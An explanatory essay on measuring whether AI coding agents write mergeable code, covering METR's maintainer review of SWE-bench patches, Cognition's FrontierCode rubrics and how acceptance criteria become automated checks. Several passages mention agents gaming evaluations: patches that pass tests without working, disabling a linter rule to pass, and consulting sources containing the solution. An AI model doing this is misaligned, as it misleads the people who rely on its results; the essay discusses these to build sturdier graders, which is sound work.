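METR reports how the reasons for refusal changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed but did not work. With Opus 4, the share of accepted patches hardly rose, but many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

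Patches that pass the tests without fixing the issue are false positives of the kind that UTBoost looked for. METR gives no overall figure for them. In the Hacker News thread *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), one commenter estimated from the chart that they were "a quarter or so" of the passing patches. If that rough estimate is right, better tests of behaviour could have caught around two-fifths of the patches that maintainers refused.

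Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, pointed out to LeadDev that the maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code. This is expected, because SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests had already screened for such breakage. Ritter also thought that many of the objections to code quality were personal opinion.

One review METR published shows how hard it can be to draw that line. According to commenters in the Hacker News thread, the maintainer objected to a code comment that repeated what the code below it did. One commenter thought the objection was so pedantic that it weakened the whole study. Another defended the maintainer, saying that anyone who later changes the code will have to change the comment too. Behavioural tests can't settle this disagreement, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

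### Other explanations for the gap

The maintainers may have guessed which patches came from AI. METR concedes that AI code has recognisable features and that a maintainer might remember a patch the project had merged. Either would widen the gap if it made reviewers harsher on AI or kinder to people. A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests that the risk is real. Reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed continuous integration. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

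The lack of continuous integration could have affected the maintainers' decisions in either direction. Without a linter's report, a maintainer may miss a fault, or may spend the review on small errors that contributors would normally have fixed beforehand. The human patches had already been through their projects' review, while the agents had only one attempt. The missing checks could therefore explain part of the difference between people and agents, and some of the rejections of human patches.

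A change in standards is another possible cause. The issues are old, and a maintainer may have refused a merged patch because the project now expects something different. Such a refusal would be a consistent judgement by a newer standard, not noise. METR raises a related concern that projects may in future change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code.

The maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more forgiving as they went on. METR could check for this directly and found no sign of either in the maintainers' decisions.

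The assumption that maintainers would refuse every failing patch is harder to defend. METR read 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But METR had not picked these patches to be a random sample, and narrow tests were the most common fault in OpenAI's audit of Verified. Still, even if maintainers would accept one in ten of the failing patches, the average acceptance rate would rise by only about four percentage points before adjustment.

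METR thinks better prompts and harnesses would probably fix many of the quality problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Vercel's success with a documentation index makes such fixes plausible, at least for conventions that a project has written down.

### A weak result about progress

The adjusted acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and it is estimated from a line fitted to just five models. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score for Sphinx and pytest, but faster for scikit-learn.

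Even a solid difference between the gain in test pass rate and the gain in maintainer acceptance would be easy to misread. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, a model series that rises from 40% to 60% on the tests will rise from 20% to 30% in maintainer acceptance. It gains half as many percentage points with maintainers, although its passing patches are no worse than before.

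Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that the acceptance rate had not improved since early 2025. The post tested how well different lines predicted each model's rate from the other four. A rising line had an error score of 0.0129, a line with a single step up after the first model scored 0.0117, and a flat line did best at 0.0100. The author took this as evidence that models had not become better programmers for over a year. However, the flat line also beat the single step, which was the pattern the author believed in. With only five points, a flat line can easily win even if the true rate is rising moderately, because a slope estimated from four points is so unreliable.

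LessWrong commenters replying to *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the sample mixed companies' flagship models with cheaper ones and stopped before Opus 4.5. METR staff differed among themselves on how to read the data. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Beth Barnes thought it possible that the acceptance rate had stayed fairly flat, while David Rein said that mergeability was "definitely increasing". The data on these five models cannot settle the question and do not cover the much stronger agents of late 2026.

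### What one reviewer's verdict is worth

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that their own projects had merged. This is a problem for a benchmark that replaces the tests with a maintainer who accepts or refuses each patch, because a model that wrote code exactly as good as those patches would score 68%.

Disagreement between reviewers is surely part of the reason. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), a study of the OpenStack and Qt projects, describes a Qt patch that one reviewer approved with the top score and another blocked with the lowest. They argued for five days over whether the patch's scope was broad enough and never agreed. METR's study cannot show how common such disagreement is, because METR does not report any case of two maintainers judging the same patch. Scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, but METR divided the patches between them.

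The same limitation affects the comparison of projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest's gap may be larger because the project has stricter standards, because its one reviewer was stricter, or because the agents wrote worse patches for it. A benchmark with one maintainer per project would have the same problem.

Adding reviewers helps only modestly. If each reviewer has an independent 68% chance of accepting a good patch, a majority of three will accept it 76% of the time. If the refusals come from a change in the project's standards, all three will tend to refuse the same patches, so voting won't help.

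The progress ratings look more promising. The human patches averaged about 90%, which suggests that the maintainers thought most of them were nearly right but disagreed about whether the remaining faults justified sending a patch back. Benchmark builders can ask maintainers separately what a patch must do and which failures are serious enough to block it. A maintainer can still be wrong or idiosyncratic about either, but another maintainer can then see the requirement and dispute it.

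Maintainers also have to review new patches for each new model. A review grades one patch, so the 265 reviews of passing patches gave scores for five models and cannot be reused for a sixth. A new model that passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 would need about 60 more reviews. METR's *Notes*, where the March study appeared, listed no repeat with newer models by mid-November 2026. To grade every new model, a benchmark needs its maintainers to write down their requirements once, in a form that can be applied to patches they will never read.

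## Maintainers are recruited to write tasks and acceptance criteria, June 2026

On 8 June 2026, Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, published FrontierCode, a benchmark for which maintainers wrote both the tasks and the grading standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first benchmark to measure whether a patch is mergeable. METR had already measured this for five models, but its maintainers had to read every patch. FrontierCode's maintainers write a request and a rubric for each task in advance. The rubric is a weighted list of criteria, each stating one requirement for the patch, and software applies it to the patches that later models submit.

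The benchmark is named after FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which the best models of late 2024 scored under 2%, according to Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose writers were involved in the benchmark.

### Who wrote the tasks

More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all. If the group was close to 20 people, each wrote seven or eight tasks and spent about 300 hours on them, on average.

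Lu and colleagues name several contributors. Tomer Nosrati leads Celery, a Python system for running jobs in the background. Martin McKeaveney co-founded Budibase, a platform for building business applications. Merlijn Vos is a core maintainer of uppy, which handles file uploads on web pages, and Claudio Costa is a core maintainer of Mattermost, a workplace chat program. All four praise the benchmark in Cognition's announcement. Their praise is weak evidence of its quality because they helped make it, but their positions show that some contributors had real authority over well-known projects.

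Cognition organised the contributors into groups called eval pods, each under an experienced lead. The lead goes through a draft task with its author over several rounds before a Cognition researcher reviews it. A lead who does not maintain the project can notice an unclear request or an unfair check, but cannot easily judge whether the author's standards match the project's.

Cognition has not published how it selected the maintainers, what it paid them, or how many judged each task. METR did disclose how it recruited and paid its reviewers. Mercor's August 2026 listing for a *SWE-Bench Task Auditor* gives a rough idea of the going rate. It offered $70 to $90 an hour for checking benchmark tasks and required experience as an open-source contributor or maintainer. At that rate, a task that took 40 hours would cost $2,800 to $3,600, and all 150 tasks would cost about half a million dollars.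 Cognition may have paid quite different amounts. In an undated listing for an *Applied Engineer*, Mercor sought people to write evaluations of Devin with Cognition's research team, but the listing required general engineering experience and did not mention FrontierCode.

The number of maintainers per task is the most important of these, because one person's strictness can be mistaken for the project's, as may have happened with pytest in METR's study. FrontierCode probably has the same problem, since little more than 20 developers covered its 36 projects, and it can rarely have had two maintainers for the same project.

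### Where the tasks come from

FrontierCode's maintainers choose tasks by hand, either from chains of several pull requests or from free-form requests they write themselves, whereas SWE-bench collected pull requests automatically.

The duration library can illustrate the advantage of a chain. Suppose one pull request made the parser accept a single space, a second fixed `"1h 30m 10s"` a week later, and a third replaced a duplicate function that the first had added. An automatic collector could make a task from the first pull request alone, with a reference solution that the project soon had to correct twice. A maintainer who remembers the history can turn all three into one request and grade the answers against the code the project ended up with.

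A free-form request doesn't have to correspond to a pull request. If it doesn't, there is no published fix for a model to reproduce from training or find online, but somebody has to write the reference solution because there is no merged patch to use. Chains offer less protection because their pull requests are public. Cognition kept the prompts and rubrics private at launch to avoid contamination, but it cannot hide a project's history. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how, in version 1.1, Cognition began giving zero to runs in which the agent had consulted a source that contained the solution.

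The data company Snorkel AI released the benchmark *Senior SWE-Bench* in July 2026 with researchers from Princeton and UW–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from real pull requests in 12 projects, and most of those pull requests are by engineers with 100 commits (recorded changes) in the project. This captures how experienced contributors write code and is cheaper than hiring them to write tasks. However, a merged pull request shows only one solution that the project accepted, not which features of that solution were necessary or what the maintainer would have refused.

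Cognition also made its tasks difficult through the criteria rather than the size of the change. It grouped the tasks by difficulty into three nested sets: Diamond has the 50 hardest, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150. The best model at launch scored 13.4% on Diamond, although FrontierCode's reference patches are smaller than those of some benchmarks that agents find easier.

### What the agent receives

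A FrontierCode prompt consists of a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style. The guidelines resemble those that many projects now keep in an `AGENTS.md` file.

One published task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task description, about 50 words long, requires the agent to "encapsulate all warning logs" in a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, in `src/logger.h`, and to use it for every warning in the project. The function must add the prefix `warning:` automatically and always print to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages, even if the user has not asked for detailed output.

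The guidelines are longer than the description. They include the command that compiles and formats the code, and an instruction to add or edit tests unless an existing test covers the change. They also name the testing tools and the file where the agent must register a new test for it to run. FrontierCode can therefore fairly penalize an agent for omitting tests, which METR had asked its maintainers to overlook.

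Lu and colleagues report that their task descriptions are a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. They argue that current models need much less guidance, and that an agent should work out the maintainer's intent from the same context as a human contributor. Snorkel AI makes a similar case. Its example of over-specification is SWE-bench Pro's Google Books prompt, which is 6,008 characters long and includes about 39 names from the code.

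SWE-bench Pro's prompts are long because its tests depend on details such as exact names. Mechanize, a company that builds graded tasks for AI agents, says procedural tests are reliable but "force prompts to be overly prescriptive". A shorter prompt therefore needs tests that accept more kinds of correct answer. Some details still have to go in the prompt. The short jsonschema description, for example, specifies the new function's name, return type and file.

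### When an unstated requirement is fair

A short prompt deliberately leaves much unstated, so it could be unfair in the same way as the scikit-learn task, whose test required a sentence the agent had no way to know. OpenAI had screened out vague issues, but Lu and colleagues accept gaps in the description. They count a check as unfair if it tests for behaviour found in neither the instructions nor the codebase.

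By this rule, the scikit-learn sentence and the function name `get_annotation` in the pylint task are still unfair. But the duration library's maintainer can fairly expect a contributor to use the existing function for stripping spaces. Although the issue doesn't mention that function, a contributor who looked through the library before writing a new one would find it.

Presence in the codebase is a weak condition, though. A mature project may have thousands of files, and its older parts often follow habits the maintainers have since given up, so an agent can find precedents for opposite choices. A better condition is that a competent contributor who has read the guidelines and the surrounding code would know what to do. Even then, the agent is at a disadvantage, because a human contributor can ask questions and revise the patch after review, while the agent has one attempt.

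The jsonschema task is a good test of the idea. Some of the project's warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer requires the whole message to go through one call to the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and wrote the rest straight to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error. In shortened form, the two versions look like this:

```cpp
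// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version would put the first line in the file and leave the rest on the screen.

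The requirement seems fair, even though the prompt doesn't mention multi-line warnings and the section headed "style guidelines" only specifies which commit the agent should start from. The warnings are encapsulated so that only one place in the code determines where they go, and a programmer who took that seriously would not write `std::cerr` next to the new function. Calling the function again for each line would repeat the prefix, so a single call is the natural solution. It is less clear that a maintainer should reject the whole patch over this, since the correction would take so little time.

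### What a maintainer decides

Lu and colleagues divide mergeability into six axes. Behavioural correctness is whether the patch solves the problem, and regression safety is whether the rest of the project still works. SWE-bench's tests cover only these two. Mechanical cleanliness is whether the project still builds and passes its linter and style checks. Test correctness is whether the tests the agent wrote capture the desired behaviour. Scope is whether the patch changes only what it needs to. Code quality is whether the patch follows the project's conventions and is well designed and readable.

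The list overlaps a good deal with the faults METR's staff looked for in August 2025. METR had no separate category for scope. FrontierCode has none for documentation, so a maintainer who cares about it would presumably have to treat it as part of code quality.

Within these axes, the maintainer words each criterion, decides whether it is a blocker, and gives it a weight relative to the others. The wording should leave no room for argument, as in "`"1h 30m 10s"` returns 5410" rather than "Handles spaces properly". Failing a blocker is enough to make the patch unacceptable. The maintainer also has to make sure that no bad patch can satisfy all the criteria.

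An invented rubric for the duration task could look like this:

| Axis | Criterion | Blocker | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | `"1h 30m"` returns 5400 and `"1h 30m 10s"` returns 5410 | Yes | 5 |
| Regression safety | The existing tests still pass | Yes | 3 |
| Mechanical cleanliness | The linter reports no errors | No | 2 |
| Test correctness | The patch adds a test that fails on the old code | No | 3 |
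| Scope | Only the parser and its tests change | No | 2 |
| Code quality | The patch calls the existing function for stripping spaces | Yes | 3 |
| Code quality | The function's description mentions spaces | No | 2 |

The weights add up to 20. Some of these criteria need only a command or a test, while others may need a language model to read the patch.

A criterion's axis does not determine whether it is a blocker. Cognition's blockers include correctness checks and limits on performance and scope, while its non-blockers typically concern style, type safety and readability. But the jsonschema maintainer made a design point a blocker even though it has no effect on what the program prints. The duplicate function in the invented rubric is a blocker for a similar reason, since the maintainer had already sent a patch back over it.

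### From criteria to a score

A patch passes if it satisfies every blocker. Its score also depends on the other criteria:

score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

score = weight of the criteria it passes / weight of all the criteria, otherwise

Lu and colleagues describe the second line only as a "weighted aggregate" of the criteria that the patch passes. They report scores as percentages, so they presumably divide by the total weight.

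Suppose three agents attempt the duration task. Patch A works and has a good test, but it has a linting error and leaves the function's description out of date. Patch B meets only the three blockers. Patch C is excellent except that it contains its own function for stripping spaces.

| Patch | Weight of criteria passed | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | Yes | 80% |
| B | 11 of 20 | Yes | 55% |
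| C | 17 of 20 | No | 0% |

Patch C satisfies more of the rubric than the other two but receives no points. The scoring follows ordinary review, where a maintainer does not merge a patch with a serious fault just because its tests are good. It also prevents an agent from earning points for tidy code that does not solve the problem.

Two of the three patches pass, so the pass rate is 67%, while the average score is 45%. The average score cannot exceed the pass rate, because a failing patch gets zero and a passing one gets at most 100%. Dividing the average score by the pass rate gives the average score of the passing patches, here 67.5%. Two models with the same pass rate can have different average scores if one writes cleaner patches, and a reader who sees only the average score cannot tell whether a model fails often or passes with mediocre work.

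The weights on the blockers also set a minimum score for passing patches. In this rubric, blockers account for 11 of the 20 points, so a passing patch scores at least 55% and any other patch scores zero. If a maintainer puts most of the weight on blockers, the score will be close to the pass rate and will show little about quality beyond the minimum for merging.

Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each available reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. It averages the five results and reports the effort at which the model did best. Averaging is much stricter than Vercel's rule for Next.js, which requires only one success in four attempts.

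Snorkel AI uses no weights. According to its leaderboard page, *Software Engineering*, a solution counts towards the "tasteful solve rate" only if it passes every behaviour test and every additional quality check. GPT-5.4 passed the behaviour tests in 41.1% of its runs but had a tasteful solve rate of 16.8%, so about six in ten of its working solutions failed on quality. Patches A, B and C would all fail under this rule. Cognition's formula preserves the difference between A and B, but it requires maintainers to supply numerical weights, which they never have to do in an ordinary review.

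Those numbers matter less than the choice of blockers. If the maintainer raised the weight on the function's description from 2 to 4, patch A's score would fall from 80% to 73%. If the maintainer decided that a duplicate function was regrettable but tolerable, patch C's score would rise from zero to 85%, making it the best of the three patches instead of the worst. Maintainers can disagree about what should be a blocker, but Cognition keeps most of its rubrics private, so outside maintainers can challenge those choices only in the published examples.

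## How acceptance criteria become deterministic checks

Once a maintainer has settled on a criterion, somebody has to turn it into a procedure that software can run on any patch. Cognition prefers deterministic checks, which give the same verdict every time on the same patch, wherever a criterion allows one. Lu and colleagues describe four kinds:

| Method | What the grader does | The patch passes if |
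|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds test files to the agent's finished code, runs them, then removes them | Every added test passes |
| Command | Runs a shell command, such as the build, the linter or the existing tests | The command returns exit code 0 |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the base commit | The tests fail |
| Scope | Compares the patch's files and line counts with set limits | The patch stays within the limits |

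FrontierCode also has versions of the first and last methods that use a language model, to adapt tests to the agent's code or to judge where in a file a change belongs.

### Tests that the grader adds

A classical check works much like SWE-bench's grading, except that the task's author can write tests for the benchmark instead of taking them from a pull request. For the duration library, the author could add `assert parse_duration("1h 30m 10s") == 5410`. This test catches a patch that deletes only the first space, but not one that fails on a tab between the units.

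The test author also has to choose which function the test calls. A test that calls `parse_duration` accepts any internal design. If it instead called a helper function from the reference solution, it would repeat the fault of the pylint task, whose tests needed a function named `get_annotation`. Removing the test files afterwards probably matters, because a later scope check could otherwise count them as part of the agent's patch.

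A test that depends on the clock, the network or random numbers is not deterministic, because it can pass in one run and fail in the next. *SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which one language model writes a patch and another writes a test to break it. The contest excludes such tests, along with tests that alter the program's own code or exceed a length limit. Time limits on slow code also need care, because a patch near the limit may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

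### Commands and exit codes

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, which by convention is zero for success. Test runners return a nonzero code if a test fails, and linters usually do so if they find a fault. A maintainer can therefore use the project's existing commands as criteria with almost no extra work. But the exit code doesn't always measure what the maintainer wanted to check.

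The jsonschema project is a case in point. Its command `make configure compile` corrects the formatting of the code as it compiles. A badly formatted patch may therefore end with exit code 0, because the command has just repaired it. The project's guidelines tell contributors to run `make` and ensure that no code changes remain. A grader could do the same (this is an illustration, not Cognition's code):

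```sh
git add -A && git commit -m "Agent's patch"
make configure compile && git diff --exit-code
```

The first line records the agent's patch. The second compiles and formats the code, then returns an error if any recorded file has changed.

Shell syntax can also hide a failure. The command `pytest | tee log.txt` runs the tests and saves a copy of the output, but by default the shell reports the exit code of `tee` rather than `pytest`, so the check would pass even if every test failed. The opposite mistake is to run a linter that already reports errors on the base commit, which would fail every patch that doesn't fix them. Running each command on the reference solution would expose the linter mistake but not the shell one, since the reference solution is supposed to pass.

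An agent can also pass a linter by turning off the rule it broke. A scope check that forbids changes to the linter's settings file would prevent one way of doing this, but many linters also accept a comment in the code that turns off a rule for a single line.

In *SwingArena*, Xu and colleagues run each project's whole continuous integration process in isolated containers, rather than only individual commands. They keep only tasks whose human patch passes all of the project's checks, which avoids the trouble METR had with old code. METR could not filter tasks this way because its set of tasks was fixed.

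### Running the agent's tests on the old code

Maintainers often ask for a test that would catch the bug if it came back. The reverse-classical check enforces this by running the agent's tests on the base commit, where the bug is still present. If the tests pass there, they cannot detect the bug. Lu and colleagues regard a failure there as evidence that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test.

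A test can fail on the old code for reasons unrelated to the bug, so accepting every test that fails there is too generous. Three of four tests for the duration library are examples. One always fails. Another checks `drop_spaces`, a helper function that the agent's patch introduces. The last comes from an agent that misread the task and made the parser return minutes.

| Agent's test | Base commit | Agent's patch | Reference solution |
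|---|---|---|---|
| `assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 5400` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| `assert False` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `assert drop_spaces("1h 30m") == "1h30m"` | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| `assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 90` | Fails | Passes | Fails |

All four satisfy the reverse-classical check. The test of `drop_spaces` fails on the base commit only because the function does not exist there, so it would fail even if the old parser had worked perfectly.

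The tests must therefore also pass on the agent's finished patch, which rules out `assert False`. Cognition's description of the reverse-classical method does not include this second run, but a command criterion that runs the project's full test suite would normally cover it. The test that wrongly expects 90 still meets both requirements, because the agent's code contains the same mistake.

Running the tests on the reference solution would catch that mistake. *SwingArena* has such a rule for the test-writing model, which loses a point if its test fails on the human patch. But the rule would also reject the harmless test of `drop_spaces`, since the reference solution has no function of that name. The rule suits tests that use only names already in the project or given in the prompt.

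Some good tests pass on the base commit. In a refactor, for example, a test of the code's behaviour should pass both before and after the change. In jsonschema, a test that an existing warning still appears would help catch an agent that accidentally deletes the warning, yet it could pass on the old code. A C++ test that calls the new `LOG_WARNING()` function cannot compile on the old code, so it fails there even if it checks almost nothing. The reverse-classical check therefore suits bug fixes much better than it suits this task.

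The result also depends on whether all of the agent's tests must fail or only one. Cognition's passing condition is "The tests fail", which could mean either. If all must fail, an agent loses credit for adding a test that protects older behaviour. If one is enough, an agent can pass with one good test and any number of useless ones.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is a stronger check on whether tests detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the finished program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they detect.

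Suppose the duration library's finished parser looks like this:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    text = strip_spaces(text)
    total = 0
    for number, unit in split_units(text):
        total += number * SECONDS[unit]
    return total
```

The table compares three sets of tests on four mutants. The first set only requires a positive answer for `"1h 30m"`, the second requires exactly 5400, and the third also requires `"1h 30m 10s"` to return 5410.

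| Mutant | Positive answer | Exactly 5400 | 5400 and 5410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the spaces in | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Removes only the first space | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Uses `=` instead of `+=`, so only the last unit counts | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Counts each second as two | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Mutation score | 25% | 50% | 100% |

All three sets fail on the base commit and pass on the finished code, so we need the mutation score to tell them apart. *SWE-ABS* applied much the same idea to the benchmark's own tests by having a language model write subtly wrong patches and then looking for tests to catch them.

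A low score does not always mean the tests are weak, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a mutant calls `strip_spaces` twice, no test of the parser's output can catch it, and a person may have to identify it and exclude it from the count. Mutation testing is also slow, since a thousand mutants can require a thousand test runs. And because it starts from the agent's code, a parser that wrongly returns minutes can get a perfect score if its tests also expect minutes. Cognition does not list mutation testing among FrontierCode's methods, but a benchmark could add it as a non-blocking criterion with a modest threshold.

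### Limits on files and lines

Scope checks catch patches that work but change too much. A file rule can list the files an agent may change, those it may not, and those it must delete. A size rule can limit the number of lines changed, the number of files changed, or net growth (lines added minus lines deleted). These checks are fast and show unambiguously whether a patch complied.

The author can still get the list of permitted files wrong. In jsonschema, a new test runs only if it is listed in `test/CMakeLists.txt`. If the permitted files included the source code and the test scripts but not that file, an agent that followed the project's guidelines would fail.

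Line limits are harder to set. Suppose the duration library's reference solution adds four lines to the parser, deletes two and adds an eight-line test, for a total of 14 changed lines, and the maintainer sets a limit of 30. An agent makes the same change to the parser but writes a more thorough 26-line test, with a dozen inputs on separate lines. Its patch fails because it changes 32 lines, though the same test with several inputs per line would have passed.

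Leaving tests out of the count would solve this case. Limiting net growth instead would help in others. A patch that deletes a 40-line duplicate function and adds ten lines elsewhere changes 50 lines but makes the project 30 lines shorter, which most maintainers would welcome. But a limit on net growth alone would allow an agent to rewrite 200 lines of working code for no reason if the new version was no longer than the old one.

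Maintainers usually care whether each change in a patch was necessary, and the patch's size is at best a rough measure of that. The problem probably gets worse with larger tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Two good solutions to a large task can easily differ by a hundred lines, so a fair limit on patch size has to be loose, which lets more unnecessary changes through. Because Cognition's blockers include restrictions on scope, a limit that is slightly too tight can reduce an otherwise excellent patch's score to zero.

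### One function for every warning

The jsonschema task requires the agent to replace every printed warning with a call to `LOG_WARNING()`. Cognition has published the task and the maintainer's main objection to Claude Opus 4.8's patch, but not the code that checks for that problem, so the checks below are illustrations.

The first requirement is completeness. To check it by running the program, a grader would have to trigger every warning, including those for rare errors. Searching the source code is more thorough:

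```sh
! grep -rn 'std::cerr << "warning: ' src --exclude=logger.h
```

This check searches for warnings that the code still prints directly, everywhere except in the file that defines the new function. `grep` returns 0 if it finds a match, and the exclamation mark reverses the result, so the check passes if none remain. It would miss a warning split across two lines. It would also pass if the `src` folder did not exist, because the exclamation mark would turn `grep`'s error code into success.

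The maintainer objected that Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING()` for only the first line of a longer warning and `std::cerr` for the rest. This objection is harder to check. It matters only if the two can write to different places, as they can in some real projects. ROOT, CERN's data-analysis software, has a similar function, `Warn()`, which normally returns `std::cerr` but returns a stream that discards everything if the user has set the level of detail below 1. With code like Opus 4.8's, the first line of the warning would then disappear, and the other lines would still be printed with nothing to identify them as a warning. The jsonschema prompt rules out silencing warnings, but the maintainer might well want to send them somewhere else later.

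A behavioural test of the present program cannot detect the problem. In this one, `run_example` stands for a command that triggers a two-line warning:

```sh
run_example 2> actual.txt
printf 'warning: First line\nSecond line\n' > expected.txt
diff expected.txt actual.txt
```

The first line saves the program's standard error output, and the last line returns 0 if that output matches the expected text. The maintainer's version and Opus 4.8's both pass.

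A source-code assertion can separate them:

```python
assert not re.search(r"LOG_WARNING\(\)[^;]*;\s*std::cerr", source)
```

The pattern matches a `LOG_WARNING()` statement, up to its semicolon, with a `std::cerr` statement directly after it. Opus 4.8's code contains this sequence and fails. So does the following code, which is perfectly valid:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "The schema has no identifier\n";
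std::cerr << "error: The output file already exists\n";
```

The second statement prints a separate error message, and the task covers only warnings. A person would easily see the difference, but the pattern checks only the order of the statements. Requiring the maintainer's exact form would cause a different false negative, because an agent could also keep the whole message together by calling the function once, storing the stream in a variable and sending both lines to it.

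More sophisticated tools can reduce such mistakes. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) grades refactors with rules that match the parsed structure of the code, so differences in spacing and line breaks don't matter. One rule accepts any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`. A rule for a wanted pattern must match nothing in the old code and something in the human's finished version, and a rule for an unwanted pattern must do the reverse. A language model then discards rules that enforce arbitrary choices, such as exact names. In a small sample, a human expert agreed with 80% of its decisions.

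This procedure could produce the rule that old-style warnings must be removed, but it would reject a rule against `std::cerr` directly after `LOG_WARNING()`. The old code has no `LOG_WARNING()`, and the maintainer's solution doesn't mix the two, so the pattern appears only in the agent's code. A maintainer can add such a criterion after seeing how agents fail, but a tool that learns only from the human's change can't learn it.

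There is also a way to test the maintainer's worry by running the code. The prompt fixes the function's name, return type and file, so a grader could make the future change itself, by replacing the agent's function with one that writes to a file:

```cpp
inline auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  static std::ofstream file{"warnings.txt"};
  return file << "warning: ";
}
```

The grader would then rebuild the program, trigger the warning and check that `warnings.txt` contains the whole message. Opus 4.8's version would still print the second line to the screen.

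| Patch | Output test | Source assertion | Replaced function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole warning | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Opus 4.8's mixture | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A warning, then a separate error | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| One call, with the stream in a variable | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The test that replaces the function gives the right verdict on all four. It takes more work to write and covers only the warnings it triggers, so the search for old warnings would still be useful. The same method could enforce the duration library's rule against duplicate code. A test would replace the existing function for stripping spaces with one that records each call, then check that `parse_duration` called it. The maintainer has to know what might change later in the first case, and which existing function matters in the second.

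### Turning old review comments into tests

Maintainers have already written down many of their objections in reviews of past pull requests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, used a language model to convert such comments into tests. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, grades AI review tools. A tool reviews a pull request, a coding agent revises the code as the tool suggests, and the tests check whether the revision addresses the problems the human reviewer raised.

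A reviewer for python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat programs, pointed out that a contributor's new function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the malformed input `[1]`. The resulting test calls the function with `[1]` and requires it to return `False`, so any correct fix would pass.

The conversion started with 1,313 comments from 671 pull requests. Two researchers labelled 100 comments by hand, according to whether each raised a specific problem that a test could verify. They used these labels to refine a prompt for GPT-5.2, which sorted the rest. The model then received each remaining comment with the code before and after the contributor addressed it, and had up to three attempts to write a test that failed on the earlier version and passed on the later one. After a failed attempt, it received the error messages.

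Finally, Claude Code received the human comment, without the test, and tried to revise the original patch. Zhang and colleagues kept the test only if the revision passed it.

| Stage | Comments left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,313 | 100% |
| Specific and verifiable | 595 | 45% |
| Converted into a test that fails before and passes after | 481 | 37% |
| Passed by an agent that followed the comment | 234 | 18% |

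The 18% understates how many objections can be turned into tests, because the original comments included questions, thanks and praise. The model converted 81% of the 595 comments that raised a verifiable problem, but about half of the resulting tests failed the last stage. Some of these failures may have been the agent's fault, but others probably came from tests that required details the comment didn't mention. Discarding all of these tests makes the benchmark fairer but also removes some good ones.

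Only 42 of the 234 surviving tests call the code they judge and check the result. The other 192 (82%) inspect the source text, or the names and interfaces in it, without running the code. This is partly because some reviewers' requests are about how the code is written. For example, a reviewer on PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library, wanted `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` in place of `IS_COLAB` for consistency with the existing code. But a model can also write a test that just searches for words the contributor's fix introduced, and requiring the test to fail before the fix and pass after it does little to prevent this.

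An example from the analytics company PostHog shows the danger. A contributor added a database field for a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters. The reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because three 60-character names would use up the space. The test looks for `TextField` in the source code. Claude Code's review also objected to the limit, but suggested raising or documenting it, and the resulting revision failed the test. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the test works, since a higher limit only postpones the problem.

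The reviewer's reason seems to be mistaken, though. In the code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the limit applies to each name in the list, not the whole list, so three 60-character names would fit. Claude Code had interpreted the limit correctly. A `TextField` may still have been the better choice, but a maintainer writing the criterion from scratch might have accepted a limit long enough for any real column name.

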